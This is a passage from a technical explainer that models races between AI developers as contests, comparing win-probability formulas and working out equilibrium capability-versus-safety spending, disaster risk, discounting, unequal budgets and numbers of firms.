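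Let d be developer 1's lead in effort, x₁ − x₂, and suppose its luck turns out to be z. It wins if its rival's luck is below z + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−z − d)). Writing u for exp(−z), this is exp(−u·exp(−d)). Over all the possible values of z, u follows an exponential distribution with a rate of 1, and averaging over it gives

f = ∫₀^∞ exp(−u)·exp(−u·exp(−d)) du = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

This is the logistic form with m = 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the logistic form for their technology race and give the luck a scale of 1/m, so a higher m means less luck. The standard deviation of the luck is about 1.28/m, in the same units as effort.

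If luck is normally distributed instead, the formula becomes

f = Φ((x₁ − x₂)/τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two developers' luck. A small τ corresponds to a high m. This form suits a performance that is the sum of many small, independent influences. Jia and colleagues cite Lazear and Rosen (1981), who studied tournaments among workers in a labour market, as an example of its use. They suggest that it is less popular than the ratio form because nobody can write Φ as a simple formula, which matters little to someone solving a model on a computer.

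Armstrong and colleagues' game with unknown capabilities belongs in the same family, with each team's random capability acting as its luck.

The ratio form can also be derived from a model of effort and luck, in which luck multiplies effort. In the simplest case, which Jia and colleagues attribute to Hirshleifer and Riley (1992), performance is effort times an exponentially distributed random number, which gives the ratio form with m = 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the ratio form is the logistic form with the logarithm of effort in place of effort.

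The logistic form also has a waiting-time version, in which a project's success rate is proportional to exp(m·x), and this helps a modeller choose between the two forms. With m = 1, raising effort from 3 to 6 would multiply a developer's success rate by about 20 under the logistic form, but only double it under the ratio form. If x is money or computing power and varies widely, the logistic assumption looks extreme. If x is already a logarithmic measure, such as the number of times a developer has doubled its computing power, the logistic form is the natural choice and is equivalent to the ratio form applied to computing power itself.

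### What the axioms settle

Another way to choose a formula is to list properties that it should have and see which formulas are left. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, did this for both forms. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out the argument with five properties:

- Any contestant that makes some effort has some chance of winning.
- A contestant's chance rises with its own effort and falls with its rivals'.
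- Only efforts matter, so contestants who swapped efforts would swap chances.
- In a contest among some of the contestants, the efforts of those who stay out make no difference.
- If a contestant drops out, the others' chances keep the same proportions to each other.

The first property excludes the deterministic rule. Together, the properties imply that each contestant's chance is its own score divided by the sum of everyone's scores, where the score depends only on effort. If multiplying all efforts by the same number also leaves the chances unchanged, the score must be x^m, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to all efforts leaves the chances unchanged instead, the score must be exp(m·x), which gives the logistic form. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterizes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of these last two requirements, which gives intermediate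 options to modellers who find both too rigid.

Corchón considers the fifth property debatable and gives a counterexample from a sports league with three teams. Team 1 reliably does better than team 2 in their matches, but team 3 always loses to team 2 and is equally likely to beat team 1 twice or lose to it twice. With all three teams, teams 1 and 2 each win the league half the time, but without team 3, team 1 always wins. The odds between teams 1 and 2 change because team 3 affects them differently. A new AI laboratory that hired mostly from one of its rivals could have a similar effect.

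With only two developers, the axioms give no reason to prefer the logistic form to the normal form. The fourth and fifth axioms then impose no meaningful restriction, and the normal form satisfies the others while depending only on the difference in efforts.

### Which formula suits which race

The ratio form fits a race in which developers make many separate attempts at the same discovery and a developer's chance depends on its proportional lead. Doubling the number of laboratories or experiments doubles the rate of success, whether the field is small or large. The ratio form also gives the same results whether budgets are in dollars or euros.

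The logistic form fits a race in which performance has a meaningful scale and a lead of a given size has the same effect at every level of performance. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it because the size of the difference in capabilities matters for success. They mention that scientists in the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme worried about a rival catching up. This is weak evidence for the logistic form, since a lead can be a ratio as well as a difference. A better reason is that performance in their model, as in the 2013 one, is capability minus safety, which can be negative, and the ratio form cannot handle negative numbers.

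Hirshleifer based his own argument on war. He thought the ratio form suited an idealized battle on open ground with full information, and the logistic form suited conflicts in which the weaker side can take refuge or the stronger side gets tired. He also thought that extra forces should help most when the two sides are nearly level, and cited a study of Second World War battles whose results broadly supported this. The logistic curve is steepest when the two efforts are equal. The ratio curve is steepest at zero effort if m is 1 or less. If m is 3, it is steepest when a contestant's effort is about 79% of its rival's and its chance of winning is one third.

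Nobody has shown that research follows the same pattern as battles, so a modeller cannot simply apply this argument to research. But it is a reason to ask people who know the technology whether an extra million dollars adds more to a project's chance of deploying first when the project is just starting or when it is level with its rival.

Choosing m requires a similar judgement. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when developers must search a wide range of ideas to find one that works, and high when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one. By that reasoning, a race to scale up a known method is more decisive than a race to find a new one, even if the same laboratories take part in both.

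### Zero effort

In the ratio form, a developer that makes no capability effort has no chance of winning against a rival that makes any. In the logistic form with m = 1, that developer still has a 12% chance against a rival whose effort is 2. Neither figure is obviously right, because a laboratory that stops all capability work is unlikely to deploy first if it has to build everything from scratch, but might do so if it already has a nearly finished system.

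When both efforts are zero, the ratio form would divide zero by zero, so modellers usually set each chance to 1/2. The chances still jump at this point, although the smooth formula was meant to remove the jump. In the earlier example, with equal budgets of 1, a safety probability of 1 − r and b = 0, each developer has an expected payoff of 0.5 if both put everything into safety. If one then moves 1% of its budget to capabilities, the ratio form makes it certain to deploy first, and its expected payoff rises to 0.99. In the logistic form with m = 1, the same move raises its chance of deploying first to 0.5025, and its expected payoff falls to 0.4975.

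Under the ratio form, a complete pause by both developers can never be an equilibrium as long as enmity is positive. Hirshleifer makes the same objection about models of conflict, where the ratio form rules out peace in advance but his logistic form allows it if m is low enough. A modeller who uses the ratio form and concludes that a mutual pause is unstable has therefore only restated an assumption. The jump also makes the model harder to solve numerically. Against a rival at zero, any positive effort is worse than a smaller positive one, so no best response exists, and a program that searches a grid of possible shares will return the smallest positive share on the grid.

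Removing the jump means giving up the ratio form's independence from units because, as Corchón notes, a formula that is independent of units and continuous at zero has to give the same chances whatever the efforts are. If efforts of 3 and 2 shrink towards zero in proportion, for example, the leader's chance stays at 60%. With efforts of 1 and 1 it stays at 50%, so no single value at zero fits both cases.

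The usual fix is to add a constant to each developer's effort, as if each had already done a small amount of work. With m = 1 and a constant of 0.5, two developers at zero effort have equal chances, and if one raises its effort to 0.01, its chance rises to about 50.5%. The drawback is that doubling both efforts now changes the chances slightly. For example, the leader's chance is 58.3% at efforts of 3 and 2, but 59.1% at 6 and 4.

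### Comparing values of m

A value of m from one paper usually doesn't carry over to another. In the logistic form, m even depends on the units of effort. If the two developers' efforts are 3 and 2, in billions of dollars, and m is 1, the leader wins 73% of the time. In hundreds of millions of dollars, the same efforts are 30 and 20, and m has to be 0.1 to give the same result. If m stayed at 1, the leader would be practically certain to win.

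Emery-Xu and colleagues measure performance on a scale where full safety lowers performance by one point. If m is 5 in their model, a state that abandons all safety multiplies its odds by exp(5), or about 148. In a ratio model with the same m, a developer that goes from using half its budget to using all of it multiplies its odds by 32. Roussel and colleagues' parameter for technological uncertainty, σ, works in the opposite direction from m. The race is deterministic when σ is zero, and they show results for 0.1 and 0.2. They also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which is a separate question from who would build it first.

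A modeller can compare the formulas fairly by setting their parameters so that they all give the same chance at one chosen pair of efforts. In the table below, all three give the leader a 60% chance at efforts of 3 and 2, with m = 1 in the ratio form, m of about 0.41 in the logistic form and τ of about 3.9 in the normal form.

| Efforts | Ratio | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
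| 6 against 4 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 against 0.5 | 86% | 73% | 74% |
| 3 against 0 | 100% | 77% | 78% |
| 20 against 10 | 67% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

The logistic and normal forms give almost the same chances unless one developer has a very large lead. When the efforts are 20 and 10, the developer behind has a 1.7% chance under the logistic form and 0.6% under the normal form, which could matter in a model of a developer desperate to catch up. The ratio form differs from both as soon as the efforts move away from the starting pair. Results about evenly matched developers near that pair should therefore hold under all three formulas, but results about large gaps or growing budgets may not.

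### The missing date

None of these formulas contains the date of deployment. In the waiting-time example, suppose both developers halve their capability shares and their success rates fall to 0.15 and 0.1. Developer 1 still wins 60% of the time, but the mean wait rises from two years to four, and the chance that nobody has deployed after three years rises from 22% to 47%. A model that contains only the ratio form includes the extra safety spending but not the delay. If governments or outside researchers could use the two extra years to reduce the risk, it understates the benefit of slowing down together.

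The waiting-time model includes dates, but time already spent doesn't change the developers' prospects. After three years without a breakthrough, developer 1 still has a 60% chance of winning and the expected wait is still two years. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that such a contest is hardly a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead.

Doraszelski (2003) gives the sequencing of the human genome as a case that existing models could not explain. The public Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999. But the company Celera Genomics, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft first, in 2000. In a memoryless race, the two sides' choices would not have depended on what either had already learned.

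A modeller who cares about dates therefore has to specify the success rates, and possibly how they grow as knowledge accumulates, because the rates can't be worked out from the win probability. A developer has a 60% chance of deploying first if its success rate is 0.3 per year and its rival's is 0.2, but also if the rates are 0.03 and 0.02. The mean wait for the first deployment is two years in the first case and twenty years in the second.

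## Solving for both developers' choices

In equilibrium, the two sides of the condition for moving resources to capabilities must balance for both developers, so a modeller must solve two equations together. When the developers are equal, the equations have the same form and the algebra takes a few lines.

### Two equal developers

Take two developers with equal resources, the ratio form for the win probability, and a safety probability of 1 − r. The equal budgets cancel out of the ratio form, so only the shares matter. With b = 1 − e as before, developer 1's expected payoff is

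V₁ = f·(1 − r₁) + (1 − f)·b·(1 − r₂)

At a best response between 0 and 1, the two sides of the condition are equal:

f′·[(1 − r₁) − b(1 − r₂)] = f

In the ratio form, f′ is m·f(1 − f)/r₁. Substituting this, cancelling f and multiplying by r₁ gives

m(1 − f)·[(1 − r₁) − b(1 − r₂)] = r₁

If both developers choose the same share r, each wins half the time and the bracket shrinks to e(1 − r). Then m·e·(1 − r)/2 = r, which rearranges to

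r = m·e/(2 + m·e)

Both systems are equally safe at this point, so r is also the probability of a disaster.

| Decisiveness m | Share at e = 1 | Share at e = 0.5 | Share at e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

As m grows, the share approaches 1, its value under the deterministic rule. Luck weakens the race gradually, with no threshold value of m at which the race begins or ends. Even at m = 1, where luck plays a large part, developers with an enmity of 1 still run a one-in-three risk of disaster that neither wants.

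Decisiveness and enmity enter the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on the equilibrium share. The formula also removes the odd result that even a trace of enmity is disastrous. At an enmity of 0.001 and m = 6, the developers put 0.3% of their resources into capabilities, and m would have to reach 2,000 for them to put in half.

The exact shares depend heavily on the assumption that safety is 1 − r. If safety is instead (1 − r)^a, the same steps give r = m·e/(2a + m·e). A small a means that a developer keeps most of its safety until it has moved nearly all its resources to capabilities. With m and e both at 1, the share is 0.5 if a is 1/2 and 0.2 if a is 2. The risk of disaster varies less, at 29% and 36% respectively, compared with 33% in the original example. When moving resources to capabilities reduces safety less, developers move more of them, which offsets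 much of the safety benefit. A high capability share therefore need not mean a very dangerous race, so a modeller should report the risk as well as the share.

### Checking that the solution is an equilibrium

Setting the slope of the payoff to zero only produces a candidate. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip, and at the lower of two peaks. In this example, though, the payoff has one peak whatever m is. To see this, write B for b(1 − r₂), which is what developer 1 expects if its rival wins. Then

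V₁ = B + f·(1 − B − r₁)

Developer 1 controls only the second term, which is its chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. As r₁ rises, f grows at the relative rate m(1 − f)/r₁, which falls because 1 − f shrinks while r₁ grows. The advantage of winning shrinks at the relative rate 1/(1 − B − r₁), which rises with r₁. The two rates are therefore equal at no more than one value of r₁. Developer 1 gains by moving resources to capabilities when r₁ is below that value, and by moving them back when r₁ is above it. Where winning is no better than losing, the payoff is below B, so developer 1 never chooses an r₁ that high.

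When the developers are equal, the symmetric solution is the only equilibrium in which each picks a definite share. If r₁ were larger than r₂, developer 1 would win more than half the time, so its 1 − f would be smaller than developer 2's. It would also be less safe, which would make the bracket in its equation smaller. The left side of its equation would therefore be smaller than developer 2's, while the right side, r₁, would be larger than r₂, so both equations couldn't hold.

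When the formulas are less convenient, a modeller has to check a candidate equilibrium numerically. The safest way is to fix the rival at the candidate share, calculate the developer's payoff for shares from 0 to 1, including both ends, and look for any payoff higher than the one at the candidate share. It also helps to start from several pairs of shares and let each developer reply in turn to the other's latest choice, which may reveal a second equilibrium.

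These replies behave very differently from the undercutting under the deterministic rule. With m = 1, e = 1 and a rival starting at 0.5, successive best responses are 0.366, 0.341 and 0.335, quickly settling at one third. With m = 6, they rise instead, through 0.60, 0.67 and 0.71 towards 0.75. Near the equilibrium, with e = 1, each reply closes more than half of the remaining distance, however large m is.

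### Capability minus safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues give states the same payoffs as the teams in the 2013 model and set performance equal to capability minus safety, but they replace the deterministic rule with the logistic form.

One more unit of safety costs a state one unit of performance, which lowers its chance of winning at the relative rate m(1 − f). At a best response below full safety this loss balances the gain, and the condition is

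m(1 − f)·(s₁ − b·s₂) = 1

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that when capabilities are known, the equilibrium has no explicit formula in general. It does have one if the capabilities are equal. Then f is 1/2 and s₁ = s₂, so m·e·s/2 = 1 and

s = 2/(m·e), or 1 if 2/(m·e) is greater than 1

The table compares this with the safety probability from the ratio form, 2/(2 + m·e), at an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness m | Safety, logistic form | Safety, ratio form |
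|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The scale of m differs between the two forms, so a row does not compare races in which luck matters equally. But no choice of scale would remove the difference at the top of the table. In the logistic form, two equal states are completely safe as long as m is at most 2/e, about 2.2 here. In the ratio form, they are completely safe only if m or e is zero, because the win probability jumps at zero effort. At a tie, the slope of the win probability is always m/4 in the logistic form, but in the ratio form it is m/(4r), which becomes very large when both developers spend little on capabilities.

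Whether a race can be harmless therefore depends on the formula, which is a good reason to run both. The two columns converge as m rises, because both developers then spend nearly everything on capabilities and m/(4r) is close to m/4.

Larger budgets also have different effects in the two forms. If two developers with equal budgets k follow the logistic form, with an effort of k·r and a safety probability of 1 − r, their equilibrium safety is 2/(m·k·e), capped at 1. With m = 3 and e = 0.9, a budget of 1 gives a safety of 0.74, and doubling both budgets halves it to 0.37. In the ratio form, doubling both budgets leaves safety unchanged. The logistic result comes partly from assuming that safety depends only on the share of the budget spent on it. A developer with twice the budget spends twice as much on safety at any given share, and it would be hard to defend the assumption that the extra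 spending buys no safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when both states know both capabilities, the game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium for every m above zero. Each state has a single best response for the same reason as before. As a state adds safety, the relative reduction in its chance of winning keeps growing, while the relative improvement in s₁ − b·s₂ keeps shrinking. A modeller can therefore raise m as far as necessary and still have an equilibrium.

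As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Armstrong and colleagues' result, the smaller of Δ/e and 1, where Δ is its lead in capability. The second state's safety approaches (1 − e) times the leader's. The deterministic rule also allowed equilibria in which the leader was somewhat less safe. If chance plays any part in the race, the second state might win, so it has to account for the risk from its own safety level, and only the equilibrium described above remains in the limit.

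The risk at a finite m can be higher than under the deterministic rule. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk was 80% under the deterministic rule, but it is 83% at m = 20. The leader's safety is slightly better, at 0.21 instead of 0.20, but the second state wins 24% of the time with a safety of only 0.07. In simulations averaged over many possible gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly found that risk rose steeply with m and then fell slightly after m passed 20.

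### When losers pay too

Readers who know the economics of contests may expect trouble at m = 2. In Tullock's contest, a player pays for its effort even if it loses, so a player that spends x to compete for a prize worth 1 has an expected payoff of f − x, where f is its chance of winning. At a symmetric solution, f′ is m/(4x). Setting this equal to 1, the cost of one more unit of spending, gives x = m/4.

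Each player's expected payoff is then 1/2 − m/4. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explain why this cannot be an equilibrium when m, which they call R, is above 2. The expected payoff is negative, so a player would do better to spend nothing and get zero. But one player spending nothing is not an equilibrium either, because the other should then cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first should start spending again.

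The next table shows the difference at m = 3. The formula gives a capability share of 0.6 in the race with an enmity of 1 and spending of 0.75 in Tullock's contest. Each column shows a player's expected payoff from various choices while its rival stays at the solution.

| Share or spending | Race, rival at 0.6 | Tullock's contest, rival at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.029 | −0.181 |
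| 0.4 | 0.137 | −0.268 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | −0.261 |
| 0.7 | 0.184 | −0.252 |
| 0.75 | 0.165 | −0.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.141 | −0.252 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.297 |

In the race, a developer's payoff has one peak, at 0.6. In Tullock's contest, the payoff has a local peak at 0.75 but is higher at zero, so 0.75 is not an equilibrium, though someone who checked only the slope and curvature there would mistake it for one.

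Lost safety hurts a developer only if it deploys first, so its expected loss shrinks with its chance of winning, and it never does better by dropping out. In Tullock's contest, however, a player pays the full cost of its effort even if it has hardly any chance of winning. When m is above 1, the first units of spending raise that chance very little, so a moderate effort can leave the player worse off than either a serious effort or none.

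A mixed strategy replaces the missing equilibrium. Each player picks its spending at random with fixed probabilities, so its rival can't plan around a definite figure. Every amount a player might pick must give the same expected payoff, since otherwise it would drop the worse ones. Baye and colleagues work out a small case with m = 3, a prize of three dollars and bids in whole dollars. Each player bids nothing with probability 1/7, one dollar with probability 3/7 and two dollars with probability 3/7. All three bids give an expected profit of 3/14 of a dollar, about 21 cents.

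Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proves that if players can bid any amount, then for any finite m above 2, a symmetric equilibrium puts all the probability on infinitely many separate bids, which get closer together as they approach zero. With m = 3 and a prize of 1, his numerical solution has each player bid about 0.60 with probability 79%, 0.14 with probability 14%, 0.05 with probability 4%, and smaller amounts otherwise. The expected profit is zero. Ewerhart calls the intermediate bids "halfhearted" because they are too low to beat a serious bid and higher than needed to beat a token one.

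An experiment from 1989 shows how relying on the slope can give a modeller the wrong prediction. Baye and colleagues report that Millner and Pratt offered pairs of players a prize worth eight dollars. With m = 1, the formula predicts that each player will spend two dollars, and they spent 2.24 on average. With m = 3, it predicts six dollars each, for a combined total 50% larger than the prize. The players spent an average of 3.34 each, or 84% of the prize combined. Baye and colleagues prove that in an equilibrium the players' combined spending can never exceed the prize on average, so the apparent failure of the theory was an error in the six-dollar prediction.

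According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, the symmetric solution for n players fails once m exceeds n/(n − 1), so the limit falls as players are added, from 2 for two players to 1.5 for three. None of these limits applies to the race in the worked example, so restricting m to 2 or less there would rule out the most dangerous cases for no reason.

The limits can come back if the race changes. Suppose that each developer's system can cause a disaster whether or not that developer deploys first, and that the two risks are independent. Then everyone survives with probability s₁·s₂, and developer 1 expects

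V₁ = s₁·s₂·[f + (1 − f)·b]

With an enmity of 0.5 and m = 6, the symmetric solution has both shares at 0.5 and an expected payoff of 0.1875. A developer that put everything into safety instead would be certain to lose, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.25, because it values its rival's success and would no longer add to the danger. The symmetric solution is therefore not an equilibrium. With the ratio form and safety at 1 − r, this happens whenever m exceeds (2 − e)/(1 − e), which is 3 at an enmity of 0.5. It never happens at an enmity of 1, because a developer that places no value on its rival's success gains nothing by dropping out.

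Emery-Xu and colleagues study a milder change, in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's. They are thinking of technologies that need several risky tests, such as the satellite launches of the space race. Counting the loser's safety makes developers less careful. In the worked example with m and e at 1, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's raises the equilibrium share from 1/3 to 1/2. A developer that wins now gets only half the benefit of its own caution, and the other half goes to its rival when the rival wins. For states with known capabilities, they found numerically that the risk kept rising as the loser's weight grew, at both moderate and high decisiveness.

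### What the developers would choose together

If two equal developers both choose the same share r, each expects a payoff of (1 − r)(1 + b)/2. This is largest when r is zero, so they would choose zero if they could sign a binding agreement. Without one, each expects only a fraction 2/(2 + m·e) of that maximum in equilibrium. With an enmity of 1, each would expect 0.5 under the agreement, compared with 0.33 in equilibrium when m = 1 and 0.125 when m = 6.

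The size of the loss is a useful measure of how harmful the race is, but the agreement makes no sense as advice. Under it, both developers put nothing, or as near to nothing as possible, into capabilities, and in the model one of them still deploys a perfectly safe system. Because the win probability doesn't include when deployment happens, the model has no penalty for delay, even if the developers put only a millionth of their resources into capabilities. In reality they might wait for centuries. The logistic model has the same gap, though less obviously, since a state with full safety still has some performance but there is no penalty for the time it takes.

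Fudenberg and Koh avoid this by giving development a value of its own. Their firms earn profits from their existing technology. Further development raises those profits but also exposes the firms to a disaster that would end them permanently. A firm with no rival keeps developing until the proportional growth in its profits falls to the disaster rate. For example, it continues if development would raise profits by 10% a year and the disaster rate is 4% a year. They show that two competing firms never stop earlier than a firm with no rival would, provided each immediately sees when the other stops.

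The worked example can also include delay. Use the waiting-time version of the ratio form with m = 1, and let a developer that puts everything into capabilities have a success rate of 0.5 a year, so that a share r gives a rate of 0.5r. With an enmity of 1 and a discount rate of d, developer 1 expects

V₁ = 0.5·r₁(1 − r₁)/(0.5·r₁ + 0.5·r₂ + d)

The discount rate acts like a third contestant whose win is worth nothing, so a developer that delays loses value even if its rival delays too. The table gives the equilibrium and the best common share, with the mean wait for the first deployment.

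| Discount rate | Equilibrium share | Mean wait | Best common share | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3.0 years | towards 0 | no limit |
| 1% | 0.34 | 2.9 years | 0.09 | 11 years |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 0.18 | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 0.38 | 2.7 years | 0.23 | 4.3 years |

The discount rate hardly affects what competing developers do, because they were already hurrying for fear of losing, but it greatly affects what would be best for them jointly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, half of the equilibrium share would be worth spending even without a race, and the developers would accept an 18% risk of disaster to avoid a longer wait. A static model would attribute the whole 36% to competition.

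## Unequal resources and more than two developers

Developers rarely have equal budgets, and a race often has more than two developers. The ratio form can handle both cases. Unless stated otherwise, the examples below keep m and e at 1, a safety probability of 1 − r and no discounting.

### One developer with twice the resources

Suppose developer 1 has resources of 2 and developer 2 has resources of 1. Developer 1's win probability is then

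f = 2r₁/(2r₁ + r₂)

A 1% rise in effort still multiplies a developer's odds by 1.01, whatever its budget, so the best-response conditions look the same as for equal developers:

(1 − f)(1 − r₁) = r₁ and f(1 − r₂) = r₂

Solving each for the share gives

r₁ = (1 − f)/(2 − f) and r₂ = f/(1 + f)

These shares also have to produce the right odds, f/(1 − f) = 2r₁/r₂. Substituting them leaves one equation in f:

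3f³ − 4f² − 2f + 2 = 0

Its only root between 0 and 1 is about 0.602. The richer developer therefore puts 28% of its resources into capabilities and the poorer one 38%, and the richer one wins about 60% of the time. The chance of a disaster is 0.602 × 0.285 + 0.398 × 0.376, or about 32%, compared with 33% when the two are equal.

The richer side is safer because it already wins more often. If both sides started with a share of one third, a 1% increase in the richer side's effort would raise its chance of winning by only 0.33%, while the same increase by its rival would raise the rival's chance by 0.67%.

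| Resources, richer to poorer | Richer developer's share | Poorer developer's share | Richer developer wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 60% | 32% |
| 5 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 72% | 27% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 79% | 23% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 93% | 9% |

When one developer has twice the other's resources, the overall risk barely changes, because the poorer developer becomes less safe as the richer one becomes safer. Only a very large gap in resources makes the race much less dangerous. Doubling one side's resources has a larger effect when the contest is more decisive. At m = 6, it lowers the risk from 75% to 59%. With m back at 1 and enmity halved to 0.5, the effect is about as small as before, and the risk falls from 20% to 19%.

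### Safety by share or by amount

The richer developer in this example spends 2.3 times as much on safety as its rival, but the model still counts only the share.

Suppose safety depends on the amount instead. Let y be safety spending, k(1 − r), and let the safety probability be

s = y/(1 + y)

One unit of spending gives a safety probability of 1/2, two units give 2/3, and three give 3/4. The best-response condition becomes

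(1 − f)(1 − r)(1 + k(1 − r)) = r

| Resources | Risk, safety by share | Capability shares, safety by amount | Safety probabilities, by amount | Risk, safety by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33% | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.36 and 0.36 | 64% |
| 2 and 1 | 32% | 0.43 and 0.49 | 0.53 and 0.34 | 54% |
| 2 and 2 | 33% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% |

The two risk columns start at different levels because safety is expensive under this formula, so the useful comparison is the change from row to row. Extra money for one developer hardly lowers the risk when safety depends on the share, but it cuts the risk by ten percentage points when safety depends on the amount, even though the richer developer's capability share is almost unchanged.

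A government might have to decide whether to help the poorer developer catch up, and the last two rows have opposite implications for that decision. By share, closing the gap raises the risk slightly, but by amount, it lowers the risk.

The larger shares in the last row come from diminishing returns. Each extra unit of safety spending raises the safety probability by less than the one before, so richer developers move more of their budgets to capabilities and still end up safer. If the safety probability were proportional to spending, the shares in the unequal race would stay at 28% and 38%, and only the level of safety would change.

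Neither assumption is right for all safety work. Testing probably costs more for a larger system, which supports using the share, but a method for detecting deception in a model costs the same to invent whoever pays for it, which supports using the amount. A modeller who isn't sure which to use should run both before drawing conclusions about budgets.

### Adding developers

With n equal developers, each wins with probability 1/n, and the condition is

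(1 − 1/n)(1 − r) = r

which gives

r = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)

The share is 1/3 for two developers, 2/5 for three and 4/9 for five, and it never exceeds 1/2. The first rival does most of the damage, since it takes the share from zero to a third, while the next three add only 11 percentage points between them. For other values of decisiveness and enmity the formula is

r = m·e·(n − 1)/(n + m·e·(n − 1))

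and the ceiling is m·e/(1 + m·e). At m = 6 and e = 1, two developers put in 75%, five put in 83%, and no number of them would put in more than 86%.

These shares are the same whether the newcomers bring their own money or split an existing pool, but the average time to deployment differs. In the waiting-time version, where a developer with a budget of 1 has a success rate of 0.5r a year, two such developers deploy after three years on average. If five developers split the same total budget, the average wait falls to about two years and three months. If each of the five has a budget of 1, it falls to about eleven months.

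Splitting the pool increases the risk more when safety depends on the amount spent. In that case, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 64% to 83%, because each developer has less to spend on safety and they all pay separately for the same work. If the five have full budgets, the risk is only 68%.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about splitting a fixed pool of resources. In their model, speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. Dividing the industry's resources among more firms leads the firms to put more emphasis on speed and raises the risk that AGI, once it arrives, ends in disaster.

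They also find a critical number of firms below which each firm can expect to gain from AGI being achieved. Above that number, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway.

A small change to the worked example produces the same pattern, though this is a simplified illustration and not their model. Let a firm receive 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if another firm does, and −L if anyone causes a disaster. Adding L to every payoff and dividing by 1 + L restores the usual scale, with an enmity of 1/(1 + L). Putting that into the formula for n developers, with m = 1, gives

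r = (n − 1)/(n(2 + L) − 1)

Each firm expects (1 − r)/n − r·L once AGI arrives. This is zero when

n = 2 + 1/L

If the harm to a firm from a disaster is half the value of the prize, the critical number of firms is four. With two firms, the capability share is 0.25 and each firm's expected payoff is 0.25. With eight, the share is 0.37 and each firm's expected payoff is −0.105, so all of them would be better off if nobody ever built AGI.

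No firm gains by leaving, though. If one of the eight stopped all capability work, it would give up its chance at the prize but still face a 37% risk of disaster from the other seven, and its expected payoff would drop to −0.184. Dziuda gives this as the reason firms stay in the race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, in a game of timing, a worse catastrophe does not deter players from deploying. The loss from catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that governs when they deploy. In the present model, a worse catastrophe does affect firms' choices, because a firm can make its own system safer. Doubling L from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share chosen by eight firms from 37% to 30% and the critical number from four to three.

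### Why extra resources can help or harm

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of firms, it also makes AGI safer, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

Discounting explains how this can happen in the simplified version. A firm's rate of deployment is proportional to r, and each deployment is worth (1 − r) − r·L to it. The product is r − (1 + L)r², which rises with r at the rate 1 − 2(1 + L)r. But deploying also ends the race, and with it the expected payoff V that the firm would have had if the race had continued. At a best response the two are equal, so

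r = (1 − V)/(2(1 + L))

A firm that expects more from the race is more careful about its outcome. Extra resources for everyone bring AGI forward, so firms discount its expected value less. This raises V and makes firms safer if the expected value is positive, but lowers V and makes them more reckless if it is negative. At the critical number, V is zero whatever the budgets are, and the share is always 1/(2(1 + L)).

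The table uses a discount rate of 5% a year and an L of 0.5. The budgets in the last two columns are five times those in the previous two.

| Firms | Risk, small budgets | Mean wait | Risk, large budgets | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% | 17 years | 26.8% | 3.7 years |
| 4 | 33.3% | 7.5 years | 33.3% | 1.5 years |
| 8 | 36.2% | 3.5 years | 36.7% | 8 months |

The effect does change sign, but it is tiny above the critical number, and the change depends on the assumption that safety is determined by shares. If safety instead depends on the amount spent, as in y/(1 + y), doubling the budgets of eight firms lowers the risk from 65% to 52% (without discounting), although AGI still has a negative expected value for each firm. Using the cutoff to argue for limits on computing power therefore requires first showing that the extra money would buy little safety.

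### Four policies

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and a cautious public entrant can each improve welfare in some environments. The worked example shows roughly which environments those are.

Consolidation lowers the risk only slightly until few developers are left. Merging five developers into two lowers it from 44% to 33%, and merging the last two removes the contest. The merged project would still take some risk to avoid delay.

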